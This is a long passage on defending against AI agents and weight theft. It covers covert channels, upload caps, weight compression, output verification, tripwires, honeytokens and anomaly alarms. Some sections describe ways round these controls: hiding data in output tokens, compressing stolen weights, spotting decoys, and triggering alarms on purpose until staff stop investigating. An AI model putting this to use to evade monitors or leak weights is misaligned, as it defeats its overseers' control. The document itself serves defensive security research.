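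The model's output is by far the largest of the three channels, and it is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. At 40 million bits per second, it could transmit a terabyte in under three days. This rate assumes that the operator controls every output of a fully loaded data centre. The capacity exists because small differences in hardware arithmetic prevent an exact rerun, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that more reproducible computation could reduce it towards zero.

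That remedy works against a dishonest operator but may not work against a dishonest agent. A rerun can confirm that the declared model produced a given text from a given input. But if the model chose its words to carry a message, the rerun would produce the same words and the hashes would match. The gateway's header rewriting and fixed timing would still restrict an agent as much as an operator, and a single agent controls much less of a data centre's traffic than an operator does.

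So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs physical tests and attempts by specialists to defeat it. It also has to be the only way for data to leave the building. Researchers have shown that isolated computers can leak data through physical emissions, and the design does not address such leaks.

### Finding the channels

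A covert channel's capacity can be estimated only after someone has identified the channel. Lampson thought the number of channels in an operating system was surprisingly large but finite, and doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in even a moderately complex system. He gave six examples to cover the full range he could think of.

Twenty years later, Gligor described several systematic methods for finding covert channels. One traces how each statement in a program or its specification moves information between variables, and flags movements that the security policy forbids. This finds many channels but also many false ones. In an analysis of a secure Honeywell system, only 14 of the 68 flows that failed the check led to covert channels. Another method lists every shared variable in a table, together with the system calls that can change or read it. An analyst can build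 the table from the system's manuals, but the result is only as complete as the manuals. In one comparison, a table based on manuals missed about half the relevant calls that an automated analysis of the source code found for one variable.

Analyzing source code gives better coverage, but a careful manual analysis of one system took two programmer-years, and source code does not show hardware channels. Noninterference proofs can rule out channels nobody has thought of, but only within the formal model.

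Operators can put a limit on each covert channel they know about, but they cannot be sure they have found them all. If they calculate that a coding agent can leak at most one bit per second, that limit covers only the channels they have found. Moskowitz and Kang concluded that practical high-assurance systems can never eliminate covert channels completely, partly because the acknowledgements and shared resources that create the channels also make the systems reliable and fast.

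## Rate limits and the size of what must not leave

Operators can estimate a covert channel's capacity only if they have found the channel, but they can cap the total volume of data leaving a network without understanding any of it. If a link carries at most ten gigabytes a day, an agent cannot send more than that in its messages, however it encodes them. Message timing can carry some extra bits, but too few to matter for a terabyte of weights.

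### Token buckets and slow cables

The usual algorithm for a rate limit is the token bucket. A program keeps a counter, the "bucket", and adds r tokens to it every second until it holds a maximum of b. Each byte sent uses up one token. If the bucket holds too few tokens for a message, the program delays or discards the message. Over any period of t seconds, the bucket starts with at most b tokens and gains at most rt, so the number of bytes that can leave is at most

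b + rt.

For the coding agent, operators might set r at 100 bytes per second and b at one megabyte. The agent could send a one-megabyte patch at once, but the bucket would then take nearly three hours to refill. The agent could send at most 9.64 megabytes in a day and would need about 317 years to send a terabyte. A simpler counter that resets at midnight gives a looser limit, because the agent could send one day's allowance just before midnight and another just after.

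A token bucket is software, so anyone who controls the machine it runs on can raise the limit. Software can't speed up a link beyond what its hardware supports. For example, a serial link with a top speed of 115,200 bits per second would take 2.2 years to carry a terabyte. Buyers have to check that the speed is fixed, since software can switch many network ports between several speeds. The cap must also cover every link out of the network, or the agent can use an uncapped one.

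### The virus throttle

Rate limits can also apply to actions. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed a "virus throttle" to slow worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. A fast worm often tries to contact hundreds of different machines a second, whereas an ordinary computer contacts new machines much less often and mostly returns to those it has used recently.

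Williamson's throttle kept a list of five recently contacted machines and let connections to those through immediately. It queued connections to any other machine and released one per second. A worm that tried 200 new addresses a second would spread at 1/200 of its normal speed. Its queue would also grow by 199 entries a second, a clear enough sign of infection for the computer to stop the program automatically. When Williamson applied the rule to records of web browsing, it had little effect on normal use.

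The throttle does not need to recognise the worm, so it works against worms nobody has seen before. But it does not slow a worm that contacts less than one new machine a second, and it would not stop an agent that needed only one connection to do harm.

### Upload limits for model weights

Ryan Greenblatt applied the idea to AI in 2024, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He observed that model weights are much larger than most secrets, while the text a model writes for its users is small. If the servers that run a model can send out only slightly more data than users need, even an attacker or AI agent with complete control of those servers might be unable to get the weights out over the network before they were obsolete.

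Greenblatt argues from the economics of training that the text is small enough. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights). If a developer expected its best model to generate far more tokens than it was trained on, it would do better to spend more on training. He therefore expects such a model's total lifetime output to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and possibly smaller.

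As an extreme example, he imagines a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of eight billion people. If the developer could compress the books to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up ten terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, they would be as large as the weights. In a preliminary experiment with small models, compression got below one bit per token, but reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures.

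Greenblatt's design uses two data centres, and only the inner one holds the weights:

1. The outer data centre receives a user's question, gives it a number and passes it inwards.
2. The inner data centre generates an answer.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer using a weaker model, which both data centres hold, and sends the result outwards with the question's number.
4. The outer data centre uses its copy of the weaker model to restore the text, and sends it to the user.

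The developer must be able to tolerate the theft of the weaker model. Draft answers and the model's working can stay inside, since users rarely need them. Several independent devices would count the data on the outgoing fibre. If they all failed, the cable would still be too slow to carry the weights out quickly. The cap does not rely on the compression software, so if that software fails, users get slow or garbled answers, but the outgoing data stays within the cap.

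Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that this scheme could cheaply force attackers to break the data centre's physical security. He gave 60% to the weaker claim that compressing and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. He said he was not a security expert, and both numbers are guesses.

### How long a theft would take

The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the amount of stolen data that leaves each day. With one terabyte of weights and a cap of one terabyte a day, a thief who diverts all the output needs one day, but users would receive no answers and somebody would notice. A thief who diverts 1% of the output needs 100 days. The thief can shorten this time by compressing the weights, and the defender can lower the cap by compressing the permitted text.

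| Weights | Daily cap | Time if the thief diverts everything | Time at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed (1 terabyte) | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 100 days |
| Compressed 16-fold | 1 terabyte | 1.5 hours | 6 days |
| Compressed 100-fold | 1 terabyte | 14 minutes | 1 day |
| Uncompressed | 90 gigabytes, after compressing text to 9% | 11 days | 3 years |
| Compressed 16-fold | 90 gigabytes | 17 hours | 69 days |
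| Compressed 100-fold | 90 gigabytes | 2.7 hours | 11 days |

Slowing a theft is useful only if somebody detects it in time or the model becomes obsolete first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. They estimate p at 0.1%, which gives a 100-day theft about a 90% chance of success. If p were 1%, that chance would fall to 37%. A slower theft may also be harder to notice, but their model doesn't include this effect.

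### Compressing the weights

Companies that compress models to run them more cheaply need the compressed model to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues found that this allows much stronger compression. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to about one, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%.

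Their evidence for higher compression, or for larger models, is weaker. A seven-billion-parameter model compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test, though they retrained it on only 50 million tokens. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the restored numbers matched the originals and did not test how well that model worked. A defender should still plan for a large reduction, because these are early results and thieves can spend more on retraining.

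Making the weights harder to compress has not helped much so far. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the cost of compressing it rose by only 3% to 10%. They also examined a proposal to keep rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, and found that an attacker could partly undo the rearrangement.

### Compressing the permitted text

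A language model can compress text because it predicts which words are likely to come next. In arithmetic coding, the sender uses few bits for a likely word and more for an unlikely one, and a receiver with the same model can reconstruct the text exactly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations. A general model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and small add-ons trained for particular subjects, such as code or fiction, reduced it to 9%.

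If the user does not need the exact words, the model can also rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On mathematics problems, this reduced answers to between 3% and 4% of their original size, about half the size achieved by compression alone, with little change in accuracy.

The most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the barrier attempts a problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model inside can work out the questions by running an identical copy of the small model, so only the ten answers have to leave. Of the problems that the small model got wrong and a larger one could solve, this method corrected 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

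However, much of this improvement did not come from the large model. On the easier tests, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions. In the main experiments, the large model could also refer to the correct solution, which would not be possible in normal use. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about the same research, estimates that ten-bit answers would increase the worst-case time to steal a terabyte from one day to 250 if they worked every time, but says the method is not ready for production.

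Exact compression is also difficult in practice because both sides must calculate identical probabilities, and the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. One small mismatch can corrupt the rest of the text.

### Checking for hidden data in answers

A defender can also try to reduce the share of the output that a thief can use. Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes that a small language model check how predictable all outgoing text is and block encoded weights, which would look unlike normal language. The filter could make many mistakes as long as the volume of data that bypassed it stayed small. At a gigabyte a day, two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to leave. But an attacker can still send data at a lower rate by hiding it in text that looks natural.

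Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a random number selects one. If the defender fixes the random numbers in advance, the same model should give the same answer to the same question. An attacker who hides data in the answer has to change some of its tokens, so a separate, isolated server can rerun the calculation and flag any token the model should not have selected. Checking a finished answer is more efficient than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

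Because of small differences in hardware arithmetic, an honest rerun may select a different token when two are almost equally likely, and an attacker can hide data in these cases. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues found that less than 0.5% of the information in the output remained usable for this, which would extend a one-day theft to more than 200 days. Their abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while their list of contributions gives 0.01%, a difference that matters greatly to a service with millions of users. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) later reported that an attacker could double the usable share through its choice of prompts, which would shorten the theft to about 100 days.

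Like the reruns in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, this check works better against a hacked server than against a misbehaving agent, because a rerun reproduces whatever the model itself wrote. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the case where the model reveals its own weights during normal operation. The cap on total volume applies to both hacked servers and misbehaving agents.

### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 standard

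Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights. A system that detects unusual bandwidth use can block the suspicious traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the controls first among its main security improvements and describes them as more experimental than the others.

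The announcement gives no figure for the cap. In 2025 Anthropic had not yet reached its intended limit, but it expected to reach rates low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The security standard that the controls supported did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that specifically target the company. Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which had the unplanned benefit of improving its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

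*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of five security levels, would go further. It is meant to protect AI developers against the most capable state attackers, and it places the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves" on a network with no outside connections. Its control SC-7(10), which adapts an existing US government control against exfiltration, requires hardware to limit the outward flow from each enclave. The hardware should hold the limit even if nobody detects an attempted theft. Developers are to set the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. The control assumes that the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other measures where it is not.

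This hard limit would also affect legitimate work. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, and each enclave must be in a single building. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because the sites normally need to exchange large amounts of data, and they list this as an open question. The draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned AI, though they expect defences against states to overlap with them substantially.

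### Heavy traffic, sudden peaks and disks

The main objection to upload limits is that normal traffic may be as large as the weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces roughly a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about the same amount of space. A reader of the post suggested one to ten terabytes for both the weights and the daily output of a single data centre, and its author largely agreed. A data centre that sends out ten terabytes a day could lose a one-terabyte model in less than three hours. Smaller models make the problem worse, but long reasoning before each answer does not if the reasoning stays inside the data centre.

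Images and sound need much larger caps than text. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Adding one image raises the traffic to about 50 times that amount, and adding half an hour of speech raises it to about 1,000 times. A developer could reduce the problem by generating images and speech on separate servers, so the servers with the language model send out only text.

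The cap also has to apply to the whole service, because many servers may hold copies of the same model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that a group of 72 processors running a model with 671 billion parameters needs to send about 1.4 megabytes per second. At that rate, one group would take about 11 days to send the model's 1.3 terabytes of weights. A hundred groups, each sending a different part, would take less than three hours.

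A rate limit has to allow for sudden peaks in traffic. Suppose a service usually sends less than a terabyte a day but occasionally peaks at a rate of five terabytes a day. A cable fast enough for the peaks could carry out a terabyte of weights in less than five hours. A token bucket that refills at one terabyte a day and holds 100 gigabytes would allow a fivefold peak for 36 minutes, and the weights would still take almost 22 hours to leave. Users would have to wait during longer peaks.

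Sarbakysh and Moskvin encountered a similar problem when they built a prototype that measured traffic between AI machines to show whether a developer was training a new model, which requires much more communication than running an existing one. They set a limit of one megabyte per second. Answering text questions used about 10 kilobytes per second on average, and generating images reached 700, but loading a model onto the processors exceeded the limit. A cap on outbound traffic does not restrict weights coming in, but to send a backup of the weights to another site, operators would need either an exception to the cap or a disk to carry the copy.

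Disks are also the most obvious way around a cap, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. To counter this, the Redwood Research proposal calls for a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and staff who work in groups and watch one another. The SL5 draft requires two people to be present in the most sensitive areas. These measures are expensive, and they add guards and staff to the trusted base. They still leave the defender better off, because a remote attacker or an agent would need somebody inside the building to carry the data out.

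The cap does not stop a thief from using the model where it is. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than losing the weights, since the developer can eventually discover the unauthorised use and stop it.

### Small secrets

A coding agent needs to send far less data than a public chatbot, so its operators can set a much lower cap. A few megabytes a day is enough for patches, and at that rate a terabyte of weights would take centuries to send. But the cap gives almost no protection to anything as small as a patch.

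| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 terabyte a day | Cap needed to delay it for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 10 gigabytes a day |
| A small add-on that adapts a public model to private data | 100 megabytes | 9 seconds | 1 megabyte a day |
| A harmful instruction of 200 characters | 200 bytes | 17 millionths of a second | 2 characters a day |
| The 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | 2.56 bits a day |

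No agent could do useful work under either of the last two caps. A password is even shorter than the key. A harmful instruction, such as a command that deletes a database, can do its damage as soon as it arrives, so a volume limit would have to block it entirely.

The research behind a model may also be small enough to leak despite a rate limit. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that developers can keep weights on a few secured servers, while insights into better training methods also exist in code, documents and people's heads. These insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A thief would still have to train a model, but RAND warns that stolen insights could save a competitor years of work.

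## Tripwires and anomaly alarms

Any usable cap on outgoing data is too loose to stop the theft of a 256-bit key, but operators may still notice the theft. A tripwire might go off when someone logs in with a password that belongs to nobody, and an anomaly alarm might go off when a user who reads about 20 files a day reads 2,000. Anomaly alarms are much harder to design and produce many more false alarms, because the designer has to describe honest work itself rather than pick one event that honest work never causes.

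### A checker for changed files

Kim and Spafford (1994), in *Experiences with Tripwire*, describe a program that they released in 1992 and that thousands of sites soon used. Intruders who take over a computer often replace some of its programs with altered ones so that they can return later. An administrator who suspects this may have tens of thousands of files to check, and cannot rely on their dates and sizes because the intruder can falsify both. Tripwire automates the search:

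1. The administrator lists the files to monitor and, for each, the properties that may change without a report.
2. Tripwire records the properties of each file, such as its owner and size, together with hashes of its contents.
3. The administrator moves this record to a medium that the computer cannot write to.
4. Tripwire later makes a new record, usually once a day, and compares it with the old one.
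5. Tripwire reports every file that has appeared, disappeared or changed in a way the list does not permit.

Kim and Spafford knew of at least seven cases in which Tripwire had alerted administrators to an intruder. They also heard dozens of stories in which a colleague had made the changes, in some cases altering hundreds of programs without telling anyone. One administrator discovered a failing disk this way. Tripwire correctly detected a changed file in all these cases, but most of the changes had nothing to do with an intrusion.

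Tripwire is therefore a tripwire in the strict sense only for files that nobody has a reason to change. Administrators keep its reports short by telling it to ignore expected changes. For example, a log file may grow, but its owner should stay the same. Kim and Spafford considered 300 lines of output per machine per day self-defeating. They were also surprised by how often supposedly static files changed. For months they had resisted making Tripwire's record of the files easy to update, because they feared that users would store it carelessly. Users came to regard easy updating as one of the most important features.

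Seven intruders is a small number for thousands of sites. Kim and Spafford thought the most likely explanation was that people who installed Tripwire were unusually careful administrators. But some had made their first record on a machine they only assumed was clean, and at one site that machine turned out to be the first the intruder had attacked. Comparing files with a record made after a break-in shows only whether they have changed since the record was made.

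A checker could monitor the proxy's program, the allowlist and the software that runs the virtual machine, because the coding agent has no reason to change them. It cannot usefully monitor the agent's project folder, which the agent's job is to change. The checker would have to run outside the virtual machine, where the agent cannot alter it. It would report a change up to a day late. Two large sites tried to shorten this delay by running Tripwire every hour with all its hashes switched on, but one check was still running when the next began.

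### Decoy files and credentials

Kim and Spafford also hoped that administrators would place files with tempting names and useless contents around their systems and have Tripwire monitor them. In 1994 they had not yet heard of anyone doing this successfully. The idea later became common under the name "honeytoken", meaning a piece of data with no authorised use.

Symantec explains the advantage with the example of a hospital database that hundreds of employees can use. Rules about who may read which record soon become complicated, and alarms based on them often go off by mistake. The hospital can instead add a record for an invented patient called "John F. Kennedy", without having to decide who may read any other record. Nobody treats this patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably just curious.

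A decoy can also be a credential, such as a password or access key, that gives access to nothing and triggers an alert when anyone tries to use it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes how two researchers placed decoy cloud credentials on a fleet of computers set up to attract intruders. Over six days, someone using six rented machines took 53 of the credentials and tried to use each one on a commercial AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. The alert came from the cloud provider's side when the thief used a credential, so it worked even when the thief did so from a machine that had never contacted the researchers' fleet.

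For a coding agent, an alarm that triggers when the agent uses a decoy credential is more reliable than one that triggers when the agent reads it. Searching a whole project opens every file, including the decoy, and an honest agent does this many times a day. No honest task requires the agent to log in with a credential that nobody gave it. But an alarm on use triggers later, and if the decoy appears to belong to an outside service, the egress filter blocks the login before the service can report it. The operators would then need the proxy to report refused attempts, or a decoy that appears to open something inside the network.

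Decoys still produce some false alarms, because backup programs, virus scanners and curious administrators also open files. If the agent misuses a credential once in three years and a backup program touches the decoy once a month, only about one alarm in 37 is real. The operators can prevent these false alarms by exempting the backup program, but the exemption becomes part of the trusted base, since an agent that could act through the program would not set off the alarm.

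AI companies have begun to use decoys against their own agents. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (December 2026) combines honeytokens with hooks into the process that runs the model, so an agent that exceeds its task or escapes its sandbox can be stopped as well as detected.

### From audit trails to profiles of normal behaviour

Decoys do not detect an intruder who touches only real files. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed using the records computers already kept for billing to find such intruders. Its premise was that each user's habits, such as login times, session lengths and the files and programs used, stay within "normal" ranges that an analyst can establish from past records.

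The report sorts people who misuse a computer from inside into three classes, from the easiest to detect to the hardest:

- A masquerader uses someone else's account. This activity comes on top of the owner's, so it tends to appear at odd hours or in unusual amounts.
- A legitimate user misuses access that he or she really has. Large excesses should be visible, but the report concedes that nobody could detect a user who extracts two extra records.
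- A clandestine user has gained enough control of the machine to avoid the records altogether, and becomes "the little man who isn't there".

A coding agent that puts the key in a patch is a legitimate user in this sense. It has permission to read the key and to write patches, and 32 extra bytes are no more noticeable than two extra records. If the agent took full control of the virtual machine, it would become a clandestine user with respect to records made inside the machine. The 1980 report suggested that each major component keep its own records, because an intruder would then have to subvert all of them. The agent's proxy and mirror could each keep a log on a separate machine.

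The report also shows that anomaly alarms depend heavily on the monitored person having regular habits. If someone might reasonably log in at any hour on any day, no login time is abnormal, and the same is true of an agent that works around the clock.

Dorothy Denning turned the approach into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). The detector receives a stream of records of who did what to which object, when, and with what result. For each user and object, it keeps a profile, which is a statistical summary of past activity. When a new record does not fit the profile, the detector reports an anomaly. Denning's central hypothesis was that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally. If so, the detector can catch new attacks without any information about the weakness.

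Denning listed several statistical tests. The simplest is a fixed limit, for example on the number of failed passwords within a few minutes. Another uses the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values usually spread around the average. If a user reads 20 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of five, an alarm set at four standard deviations from the average sounds when the user reads more than 40. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens on at most one day in 16, whatever the pattern of the user's work. If the daily numbers follow a bell curve, it happens on only about one day in 16,000. With a thousand users, that is the difference between up to about 62 false alarms a day and one every 16 days. The designer usually does not know which figure is closer to the truth.

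All of these tests except the fixed limit learn what is normal from data that an intruder may be able to influence. Axelsson (2000) notes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that an attacker could gradually train an anomaly detection system to accept illegitimate activity.

### How many alarms are real

Axelsson's main argument applies to every alarm, fixed or learned. Because intrusions are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

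He imagines a small site with a few dozen computers that produces a million records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. Write I for "this record belongs to an intrusion" and A for "the alarm sounds on this record". Then

P(I) = 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002, and P(not I) = 0.99998.

The administrator wants to know P(I | A), the probability that an alarm is real. Bayes' theorem gives

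P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)].

Suppose the detector never misses an intrusion, so P(A | I) = 1, and gives one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary records, so P(A | not I) = 0.00001. Then

P(I | A) = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67.

Counting the records gives the same result. All 20 intrusion records set off the alarm, and so do about ten of the 999,980 ordinary ones, so 20 of about 30 alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate is ten times higher, there are about 100 false alarms, and only 20 of about 120 alarms are real.

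| False alarms per ordinary record | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

A detector with the last of these rates judges 99.9% of ordinary records correctly, yet 98% of its alarms are false.

Catching more intrusions hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. If the detector in the second row caught only 70% of intrusion records, 14 of its 24 alarms (58%) would be real, compared with 67% if it caught them all. The false-alarm rate matters much more because there are 50,000 times as many ordinary records as intrusion records.

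The absence of an alarm is also less informative than it seems. A record that raises no alarm is almost certainly innocent, but so few records are malicious that a broken detector that never sounded would still be correct for 99.998% of them.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. The same applies to AI agents. If a company's agents produced ten million records a day, and still only 20 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would again mean about 100 false alarms for 20 real ones.

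The numbers are illustrative. Axelsson chose two intrusions a day as a reasonable guess, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a capable agent. If the agent is trustworthy, that figure may be zero, and every alarm would be false. Operators would then have the most reason to ignore the alarm, and they would have no evidence about whether it works.

### Why few anomaly detectors left the laboratory

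Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detectors were so rarely used in practice after two decades of research, when machine learning had succeeded at tasks such as filtering spam and recommending products. One reason they gave is that learning systems are better at recognising things that resemble earlier examples than things unlike any example. Another is that errors do more harm in security than in recommending books, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be disastrous.

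Ordinary network traffic also varies far more than researchers tended to assume, with large bursts and strange packets that nobody sends on purpose. When a detector correctly reports something unusual, an analyst still has to work out what it means and whether it is harmful. Researchers also had few realistic public traffic records for testing their systems, because companies rarely share theirs. Sommer and Paxson still recommended using the method to look for a narrow, well-defined kind of attack in a setting the designer understands thoroughly.

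Barriers can create such a setting. The coding agent's normal traffic is nearly impossible to describe if it can reach the whole internet. But if it can reach only the mirror, the proxy logs little except package requests, and an operator can set a sensible limit on their number without machine learning. The alarm will sometimes go off when the agent starts a large new project, or when the company switches to a model that works differently, but an operator can check either explanation in a few minutes.

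### Evasion and the defensive replies

Skilled intruders can evade detectors that work well against ordinary intruders. Ptacek and Newsham showed in *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998) that a network detector may interpret traffic differently from the machine it guards, and all four of the popular products they tested were vulnerable. Wagner and Soto showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) that an intruder could make an attack look normal to a host-based detector.

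The second result contradicts Denning's hypothesis because it shows that what an intruder achieves need not depend on how unusual the activity appears. The first result occurs because the detector works from copies of passing messages, which do not contain enough information to establish what the receiving machine will do with them.

A traffic normaliser removes that ambiguity. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) place it in the path of the traffic. It intercepts messages before they reach the detector or their destination, and rewrites any that machines could interpret in more than one way. Their program processed 100,000 packets per second on ordinary hardware. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for AI data centres rewrites packet headers in a similar way, but to remove hidden messages.

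Handley and colleagues describe the drawbacks of normalisation under the heading *Normalization Tradeoffs*. A more thorough normaliser must store more information about each connection, slows traffic more, and is more likely to change something that a legitimate program relies on. An attacker can also target the normaliser, and after a restart it lacks information about connections that were already open. The alternatives are to give the detector a description of how each guarded machine interprets traffic, or to have the machine report what it received. The second is unsuitable when the agent may control the machine.

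Later host-based detectors examined both the order and the details of the requests a program makes to the operating system, which leaves an intruder less room to imitate normal behavior. In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, Inoue and Somayaji (2006) argued that researchers had become too preoccupied with imitation. They considered it no more important than false alarms or the range of attacks a detector covers, and held that every detector has to compromise among the three. Their argument is reasonable for a company whose intruders are mostly unskilled, but weaker for one trying to contain an agent more capable than its security staff.

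Ptacek and Newsham also pointed out that a detector that only observes copies of the traffic "fails open", meaning that traffic continues to flow if the detector crashes or cannot keep up. A normaliser or proxy in the traffic's path fails closed, because traffic stops when it does. An operator who relies on an alarm therefore needs a second alarm that sounds when the first one fails.

### When the agent can work out where the wires are

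A decoy works only if the intruder cannot distinguish it from the real thing. Suppose the coding agent finds 21 credentials, one real and 20 decoys. If they all look alike and the agent tries them in random order, it has about a 5% chance of using the real one before setting off an alarm. If the agent can rule out 19 of the decoys, perhaps because nothing in the project refers to them, its chance rises to 50%. If it can rule out all 20, the decoys give no protection.

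How well a decoy works depends on how capable the agent is, even though the alarm's rule is fixed. A proof that the alarm sounds whenever anyone uses a decoy credential does not establish whether the agent will use it. Agents also have advantages over most human intruders in spotting decoys. Their training data probably includes much of what people have published about decoys, and they can check every file in a project for inconsistencies without getting tired.

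Some evidence suggests that decoys nevertheless work on AI systems. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports tests in which deceptive text led attacking AI agents to decoys and dead ends, reducing their success by up to 91% and making a successful attack 23 times as expensive. Those figures are for particular agents in 2026, and later models might learn to recognise such text. Defenders can also use AI models to write more convincing decoys, so it is not obvious which side will gain.

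Some tripwires need no secrecy. The coding agent has no legitimate reason to connect to the server with the weights, so the operators can sound an alarm on any attempt. They could even tell the agent about the alarm, because it cannot fetch the weights over the network without connecting to that server. Decoys lack this advantage because the agent can cause the harm without touching them. Operators should check for other routes to the same harm, such as a backup of the weights on another server, which would let the agent avoid the alarm.

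Keeping a tripwire secret can also forfeit its value as a deterrent. Several of Tripwire's users went to great lengths to conceal it, and one hid it behind three layers of other programs. Kim and Spafford doubted that this was desirable. One of them had heard of an underground publication that warned intruders to take special care with systems running Tripwire, and they suggested that advertising the program, even falsely, might deter attacks. An AI agent that suspects decoys everywhere might likewise leave real credentials alone. It might also wait for a credential it is sure is real, and the operators would see the same good behaviour in both cases.

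An agent that has located an alarm could also set it off on purpose. After 50 alarms with innocent explanations, the staff may raise the threshold or stop investigating them. The agent could also trigger automatic stops, interrupting useful work until somebody disables the mechanism.

### Paging a person or stopping automatically

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something responds to it, so the response is part of the mechanism. The simplest response is to page a staff member, who can examine the context and dismiss false alarms. But people sleep, hesitate and misjudge. For example, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI let an evaluation continue after a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June 2026, and intervened only when the affected service failed a week later.

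An alarm that pages a person can prevent the loss of a whole secret only if the secret takes longer to send than the person takes to respond. Suppose the person needs 15 minutes. A link of ten gigabits per second can send a terabyte of weights in 13 minutes, so the response comes too late. With a cap of one terabyte a day, only about 1% of the weights can leave in 15 minutes. The cap therefore gives the person time to respond, but it does not help with a key, which is small enough to leave almost immediately.

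An automatic stop removes the delay, because the program that detects a connection to the weights server can also pause the virtual machine within a fraction of a second. To protect the key, the tripwire has to cover something that happens before the key leaves, such as the agent reading it without need. Operators can also gain time by delaying the output. If the proxy holds every patch for an hour, an alarm during that hour can still prevent the release.

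The difficulty with automatic stops is that they also act on false alarms. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that a stop would avert if it is, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

This means H divided by C must exceed the number of false alarms for each real one. In Axelsson's example, with one false alarm per 100,000 records, H has to be more than half of C. At ten times that false-alarm rate, H has to be more than five times C, and at a hundred times, more than 50 times C. The theft of a leading AI model might cost a developer millions of times more than losing an hour of a coding agent's work. By this calculation, the developer should stop the agent at each alarm, even if nearly all the alarms are false.

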